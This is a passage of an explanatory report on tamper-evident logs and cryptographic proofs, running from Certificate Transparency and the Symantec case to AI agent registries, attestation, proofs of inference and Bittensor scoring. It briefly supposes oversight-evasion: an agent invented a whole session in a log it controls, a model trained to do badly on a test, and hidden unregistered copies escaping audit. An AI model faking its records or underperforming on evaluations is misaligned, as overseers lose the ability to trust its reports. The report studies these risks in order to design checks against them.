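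A similar proof shows that the operator has not rewritten the log. Suppose someone saved the root, h1234, when the log had four certificates. The log now has eight, and the operator supplies h5678, the hash of the four new ones. If hashing h1234 and h5678 together gives the new root, the first four certificates are unchanged, because altering any of them would have produced a different hash in place of h1234.

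An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues propose that everyone compare signed roots, since two that conflict prove the operator cheated. This works only if people do compare them. In the original design, browsers check the signatures on receipts and leave the rest to auditors and to "monitors", services that read every new entry.

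### How the logs caught Symantec

In September 2015 Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome already required logging for that class of certificate, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the precertificate in the logs. Symantec had created it during an internal test.

Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

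In January 2017 the independent researcher Andrew Ayer found in the public logs about 270 suspicious certificates containing words such as "test". Symantec's account, *Issue T*, attributes 127 of these to CrossCert, its partner in South Korea. Symantec's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the warnings. Auditors had given CrossCert a clean report for the year to June 2016. None of the 127 dated from that year, so the audit could not have caught them. But the auditors told Symantec that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of the audit to save money, which their report had not mentioned.

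The Chrome team lost confidence in Symantec. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable for Chrome to reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and almost all the rest from that October. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

This strongly supports public logs, because an outsider with no special access found what Symantec and CrossCert's auditors had missed. But the logs supplied only the evidence. Symantec lost its business because Google controlled a browser that people used to visit the websites of Symantec's customers.

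### Billions of records a quarter

TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* counts 9.58 billion records of final certificates and 8.55 billion of precertificates for the quarter, or about 2,300 records a second in total. The number of distinct certificates is much lower, because authorities send each one to several logs. The nonprofit authority Let's Encrypt issued more than ten million certificates in a day for the first time in September 2025, according to its parent organisation, ISRG.

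Running a log at this scale is expensive. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) put the cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures a year and said such costs had limited the number of organisations willing to run a log. Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on web security, reported that five organisations ran the logs holding most of the world's certificates. A newer design is much cheaper because it stores the tree as ordinary files instead of in a database. By the third quarter of 2026, logs of this kind supplied 39% of records.

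Because the logs don't have to agree with one another, one can fail without stopping the others. In August 2026 the log Tuscolo2026h2 rejected most submissions for 30 minutes after a surge in traffic. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, reports that the log lost no entry it had accepted and stayed readable. By contrast, when Cosmos Hub's validators halted their ledger a month later, all payments on it stopped.

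### Detection, and who acts on it

The logs record false certificates just as they record genuine ones. In autumn 2026 attackers compromised the registries that manage web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed the records that show who controls an address, then obtained certificates for several Google domains. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no fault with the certificate authorities, whose checks relied on records that the attackers had changed.

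Google blocked the certificates in Chrome, then searched the logs to find and block others the attackers had obtained for different organisations. The logs limited the damage but did not prevent the attack. Google also urged owners to monitor the logs for all their domains. Large companies can do this easily, but a small clinic may not know the logs exist.

Somebody also has to punish authorities that break the rules, and in practice a few browser makers do it. In October 2026, a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated eight private keys so badly that anyone could work them out. Chrome blocked the keys and asked for an explanation. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* calls the answers unconvincing and announces that Chrome will reject later certificates under eMudhra's remaining root. Chrome will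 apply the cut-off using the timestamps on log receipts, which eMudhra cannot backdate by itself.

Browser makers can also change the rules for everyone. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use a common type of cryptography. Websites that depend on those keys have about three months to get new certificates before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning.

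This power is open to abuse. Google runs a browser, has run logs and owns many of the websites that the system protects. An authority that loses Chrome's trust cannot appeal to an independent panel. But when Google acted against Symantec, it announced its reasons, debated the plan on a public forum and gave websites more than a year to adjust. Anyone could check the evidence in the logs. A token vote would have been slower, and Symantec could have bought tokens.

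### Two drafts for AI agents' records

Two internet drafts published in 2026 would adapt this kind of record to AI agents. Individuals submitted both drafts to the IETF, which has not endorsed them.

*AIVS*, an IETF draft by B. Stone of SwarmSync.AI, links the log entries of one agent session in a hash chain. The chain covers the time of each action and the tool used, but not the inputs or outputs, so someone could change the address of a website the agent visited and the chain would still pass the check. The draft leaves these fields out so that operators can shorten outputs and remove passwords. It also acknowledges that an agent controlling its own log could invent a whole session, and recommends a separate logging process.

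*The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026), a draft by a pseudonymous author, is closer to Certificate Transparency. It describes a registry that arranges agents' records in a hash tree and signs the root every five minutes. Independent "witnesses" save each root, check that the next one extends it, and countersign it somewhere the registry cannot edit. According to the draft, this requires no distributed ledger, consensus protocol or fee.

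It also sensibly limits what a signature proves. A witness seeing a registry for the first time has no earlier root to compare with the current one, so its signature does not count as proof of continuity. An agent can log a hash of its stored memory to make later changes detectable, but the hash doesn't show whether the memory was true.

The project runs one registry, with more than 600 AI agents. Two outside reviewers each found that its checking software could accept a key supplied by the file it was checking, so a forger could have signed a fake record and enclosed the matching key. The project later found that very large logs allowed forged proofs. It fixed these faults, but by August 2026 nobody else had built a working checker from the draft alone. This version lacks the years of use that the basic design has had on the web.

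### What a shared ledger would add

Supporters of ledgers can reply that a witnessed log still depends on trusted parties. If the registry chooses and pays its witnesses, they may sign whatever it sends them. 1F916 Maintainer accepts that security depends on the witnesses' independence, and that a registry can refuse to record something. With a signed receipt, a submitter could show that the registry broke its promise to record an entry, but a registry that refuses an entry can also refuse to issue the receipt. On an open ledger, anyone who pays the fee can submit an entry, and one honest operator may be enough to add it. The fees also pay operators, whereas the cost of running certificate logs has discouraged volunteers.

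| What users need | Witnessed log | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that old entries are unchanged | Yes, if someone kept an earlier root | Yes, if someone kept an earlier copy |
| One version for everyone | Conflicts become visible when people compare roots | Yes, unless the ledger splits |
| Protection against refused entries | Weak, unless another log accepts them | Stronger, if the operators are independent |
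| No pledging of one deposit twice | Auditors can discover it later | The contract rejects the second pledge |
| Proof that an entry is true | No | No |

The reply is strongest where a conflict must be prevented. Suppose a developer pledges the same $1 million deposit to two AI registries that keep separate logs. Each log accurately records a pledge, and an auditor may notice the duplication only after the developer has broken a rule and owes both registries the money. If the deposit is a token on a shared ledger, the first pledge locks it and the second fails. A bank could also hold the deposit, so a ledger is most useful when the registries cannot agree on a bank.

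Test results don't create this problem, because two laboratories can report different scores for one agent and an official can read both. For such records, a ledger's main advantage over a log is that it makes it harder for an operator to refuse an entry. That advantage depends on the operators being independent, just as a log depends on independent witnesses. Five witnesses chosen by five rival governments would probably be harder to corrupt than the 21 operators of EOS, who voted for each other.

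One compromise is to keep the log off the ledger and post only its root there. Posting a root every five minutes would add only 288 hashes, or about 9 kilobytes, a day, however many entries the log receives. Everyone would see the same root, so it would be hard for the registry to maintain two versions of the log, though it could still refuse entries.

### Who would notice a false score

Under the example rule, a witnessed log could replace the contract. The laboratory would submit each score to two logs, and hosting companies would refuse any agent without two receipts, as browsers refuse certificates without them. A named official would read the scores and decide on suspensions.

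The owner of a website knows which certificates it requested, which is how Google noticed one it hadn't, but a potential victim of an AI agent doesn't know what the agent should have scored. If an employee typed 17 for an agent that scored 71, a hospital that the agent might attack could read the log every day without knowing that the number was wrong. The developer would probably notice if its agent's score were too high, but it would have no reason to complain about an error in its favor.

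An AI log would therefore need watchers who can repeat the tests. Suppose a second laboratory retested a random 10% of agents. A laboratory that had falsified one score would have a 10% chance of having it retested, but one that had falsified 20 would have an 88% chance of having at least one retested. Public money or a levy on all developers would have to fund the retests, because the developer of an agent with a falsely low score would not pay for one.

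## What can be proved and enforced about an AI model

A second laboratory can check a score of 71 only if it tests the same model as the first, and its check protects hospitals only if they use that same model. Food companies never found a reliable way to keep each label on the right crate. But an AI model is a set of files, and cryptographers can tie a statement to a file or to a calculation that uses it. Some of their methods began to need much less computation in 2026.

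### Hashes and attested machines

The simplest tool is a hash of the model's weights, which shows whether a developer's files are the ones the laboratory tested. It relies only on the hash function and takes no more work than reading the files once. But it doesn't show which files are running.

Hardware attestation is meant to connect the hash to a running computer. The chip's maker stores a private key inside each processor. When the computer loads a program, the processor hashes it and signs the result. An outsider can then check the signature with the maker's public key.

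TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification introduced in June 2026, gives such statements a common format for AI agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and in August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would govern the specification. OPAQUE's reason for creating it was that having a model's weights "does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026).

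A sample record in *TRACE v0.1* describes an agent that processes payments. It contains a hash of the weights, the processor's measurement of the software, a hash of the policy the agent ran under and a hash of its three calls to outside tools. It also links to a public registry that uses a hash tree, as certificate logs do.

The sample agent runs on Anthropic's Claude, whose weights are secret, so a customer couldn't recompute the model's hash and would have to trust whoever supplied it. The policy hash identifies the agent's rules, but a developer could write rules that allow almost anything.

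Attestation also requires trust in the chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's description of this protection on its H100 chips excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer and fears hackers, but it is a serious gap for AI oversight because the developer under inspection may own the building that houses the chips.

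Attackers can also divert a connection, so that a customer's software checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

The Linux Foundation's announcement reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks but gives no figure for how much TRACE slows an agent.

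### Proving which model wrote a reply

A proof of inference (running a finished model) shows that a particular model produced a reply from a particular prompt. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is much like a hash of them. It can then attach to a reply a proof that the model with those weights produced it. Outsiders can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the chip, assuming that the underlying cryptography is sound.

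This works because checking a calculation can take far less effort than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer makes this claim, with a slash separating the rows:

(1, 2 / 3, 4) × (5, 6 / 7, 8) = (19, 22 / 43, 51)

The last number should be 50. A checker picks two random numbers, say (2, 3). Multiplying the second matrix by this pair gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed answer by (2, 3) gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If the checker draws the random numbers from a large range, a cheat who can't predict them has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind for the whole model.

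Two teams published new systems in November 2026. One of them, FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 chip can process about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, once per model. Proving needed about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it keeps the weights secret.

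The other system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), works on smaller models. It proved 4,096 fragments from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Its proofs generally take 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation. They are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download.

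The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-fragment reply with zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each fragment, but one proof can cover many, so it probably overstates zkLLM's proving time. In Solberg's comparison, which adjusts for model size and text length, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

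The two systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one fragment and not the random choices that models often make between likely words. Solberg adds that a reply cut short still passes the check, as a shorter reply. Sable checks every fragment, the random choices, and where the reply stops.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next fragment of text as the original 86.3% of the time. The laboratory would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the developer would have to give it to customers, because replies from the original would often fail the check.

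FlashProve's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol. But as Pogorelec explains, the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match.

Few developers would accept a 72-fold increase in chip time for every reply, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample. If it picked one reply in a thousand, the extra chip time would be about 7%. A developer that used an unregistered model for 1% of its replies would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The developer would have to log a hash of every reply before learning which ones the regulator had picked, and customers could check that their own replies were in the log.

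### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Challenge-based checking costs little unless somebody objects. It starts like UMA's oracle, with deposits from both sides, but a program settles the dispute instead of a vote. Allen and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Each side saves a commitment, such as a hash, to its computer's memory after every step.
2. The contract asks both sides for the state of the memory halfway through.
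3. If the two match, the disagreement starts in the second half. If not, it starts in the first. The contract then asks for the midpoint of that half.
4. This continues until the sides agree about the memory before a single step but not after it.
5. The contract performs that step itself and penalises the side that got it wrong.

A dispute over a calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and one over a trillion steps takes about 40. Unlike UMA's voters, participants can't gain by guessing how others will vote. But the method needs at least one honest challenger with a copy of the weights, so the public can't use it to check a model whose weights are secret.

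It also requires everyone who runs the computation honestly to get identical results, but AI chips often produce slightly different ones. A chip keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different chips and programs add long lists of numbers in different orders. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards. The contract could then take a deposit from someone who had done nothing wrong.

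Verde, a checking system that Allen and colleagues discuss, fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different chips give identical results. However, its referee must be able to multiply large matrices, which is too much work for a smart contract.

Another system, TAO, allows for differences between chips by accepting any result within a tolerance set beforehand for each operation. It settles other cases by checking the result against a mathematical limit on rounding errors or by having a committee repeat the operation. This suits the mixture of chips that companies use, but a cheat could make changes small enough to stay within the tolerance, and the committee has to be honest.

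A regulator could also skip the dispute and inspect a few parts of every calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all intermediate numbers and then reveals a small sample. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to produce. A sample can miss a small change, so this method is best for a regulator that checks the same developer many times.

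### How far proof of training lags

None of these tools shows how a developer trained its model, which matters because a developer can train an agent to do badly on a test. A proof of training would show that the weights came from applying a particular procedure to particular data.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving took 130.6 seconds for the largest model, and committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or roughly half an hour for that model. But these times are for a challenge of 512 word fragments, and large models train on trillions. One trillion is about two billion times 512. Allen and colleagues conclude that the methods for proving training lag far behind what the most advanced models would need.

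Even with a complete proof, an inspector would still have to judge the developer's intent. If the training data contained thousands of examples of an agent giving up on a break-in, the developer might have included them to fool the laboratory or to make the agent refuse illegal requests.

### Calculations and judgements

The table applies these tools to the agent that scored 71.

| Statement | Proof available in 2026 |
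|---|---|
| The developer's files match the registered weights | A hash |
| A certain computer loaded those weights | Attestation, if the chip is sound |
| The registered model wrote the replies in the test log | A proof of inference or an unsuccessful challenge |
| The points in the log add up to 71 | Anyone can repeat the sum |
| The developer didn't train the agent to do badly | None for a large model |
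| A password left in a file counts as help | None |
| An agent that scores 71 is too dangerous to use | None |
| Nobody is running an unregistered copy | None |

The tools work for statements about calculations, which have one right answer that anyone with the same inputs can reproduce. Cryptography can't settle whether a password counts as help, which depends on what the test is for, or whether 71 is too dangerous, which depends on how much risk people will accept.

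A proof of inference could still save the jurors from having to ask whether the laboratory had tested the right model or altered its replies, so they could spend their time on the password. But the proof covers only what the model wrote. The laboratory would need attestation or a second run to show that its simulated network had also behaved as the log describes.

### Copies that nobody registered

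Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Such proofs could show that a public service uses an approved model. But a secret project would give outsiders no replies to check, and a valid proof about one model doesn't rule out another running elsewhere.

To find hidden work, auditors would need to know what all the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job and its chip-hours. They argue that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's chips, a company with 100,000 could hide 6,000. FlashProve's team ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight chips, so 6,000 could run 750 copies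 of a model that size. Such accounting might expose a huge secret training run, but it could easily miss a few copies of an agent.

The hardware used for attestation can make hidden copies harder to find. It encrypts a program's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it, which protects customers' data from cloud companies. Marino and Juels describe a service that lets developers run AI agents inside such hardware on a decentralised network. A host couldn't check whether a suspended agent was running inside the hardware, though it could refuse customers who didn't provide an attestation.

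### Deposits when a vote cannot reach the model

When token holders vote to change a smart contract, the ledger can carry out the change directly. For AI models held outside the ledger, Allen and colleagues write, "this link is broken". A vote to retrain or withdraw such a model doesn't change anything on the developer's computers. Under ETHOS, for example, it would change only the agent's certificate.

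They suggest repairing it by having developers pay deposits, which they would forfeit if they failed to prove they had trained their models as the vote required. Nobody would have to catch a developer lying, because one that stayed silent would also lose its deposit. But no developer can yet produce such a proof for a leading model, so even those that complied with the vote would lose their deposits. A scheme could start with proofs of inference, which developers can already produce for some models, and take deposits from those that fail to supply them for sampled replies.

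A deposit also has to be large compared with the profit from breaking the rule. Take a deposit of $10 million and a forbidden release worth $500 million to the developer. Let D be the deposit, G the gain and p the chance of detection. If the developer keeps its gain even when caught, p × D must again exceed the gain. That is impossible here, since a developer that was certain to be caught would still make $490 million. If detection wipes out the gain as well, the release loses money on average only if

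p × D > (1 − p) × G

The deposit then deters the developer if p is above G/(G + D), which is 500/510, or about 98%.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if the developer keeps the gain | Deposit needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 90% | $556 million | $56 million |
| 98% | $510 million | $10.2 million |

At a 90% chance of detection, taking away the developer's gain cuts the necessary deposit by nine tenths. A court could do that by ordering the developer to hand over its profits, and a hold before release could prevent the profits. A 98% chance of detection is plausible for a public product that thousands of customers use, but much less so for a private copy. Deposits also don't deter a thief who steals the weights without ever paying one.

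### How Bittensor scores AI outputs

Bittensor is a working network whose validators score AI outputs for token rewards. It is divided into subnets, separate markets for tasks such as translation. In each subnet, participants called miners do the task and validators score their results. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains that every 360 blocks, the software takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by the tokens deposited with each validator. It lowers any scores above that median, then pays the miners according to the combined result. Miners receive 41% of the new tokens, validators 41% and the subnet's creator 18%. Validators earn more if their scores are close to the median.

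For example, validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the deposits might score a miner at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The weighted median is 0.5, so the software cuts the 0.9 to 0.5. This stops validators with a minority of the deposits from inflating a friend's reward. But if the first validator had 51% of the deposits, the median would be 0.9 and the software would not cut its score.

Lui and Sun studied records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that deposits were highly concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the deposits. That figure includes miners. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could have formed a majority.

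Rewards depended more on deposits than on performance. Among validators, the correlation between deposit and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between performance and reward was about 0.50 for validators and only 0.10 to 0.30 for miners. These performance scores measure agreement among validators, so they don't show how good the AI outputs were. The day after the records end, Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may be out of date.

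Paying validators to agree gives them a reason to copy. A validator can skip the testing, repeat the scores that others have published and still be close to the median. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging this by tying more of a validator's pay to agreement with the others. That seems likely to backfire, because copied scores agree closely with the others and would earn more under this rule.

UMA's two-stage vote offers a better defence. If validators hid their scores in the same way until everyone had submitted one, a copier would have only the previous round's scores, though these might still be nearly right if the miners' quality changed slowly. Lui and Sun also propose weakening the largest holders by counting each wallet's deposit only up to the 88th percentile. In their tests this made a majority harder to assemble, but a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its tokens among several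 wallets.

Retests under the example rule could suffer from copying too. A second laboratory that had seen a score of 71 could skip the two days of testing and report 70. Each laboratory should therefore log a hash of its score combined with a long random number before either publishes. Without the random number, anyone could hash all 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The registry could also sometimes send the laboratories an agent whose abilities it already knew, to catch laboratories that were guessing. But if two honest laboratories scored an agent at 58 and 63, on either side of the threshold, somebody would still have to decide whether to suspend it.
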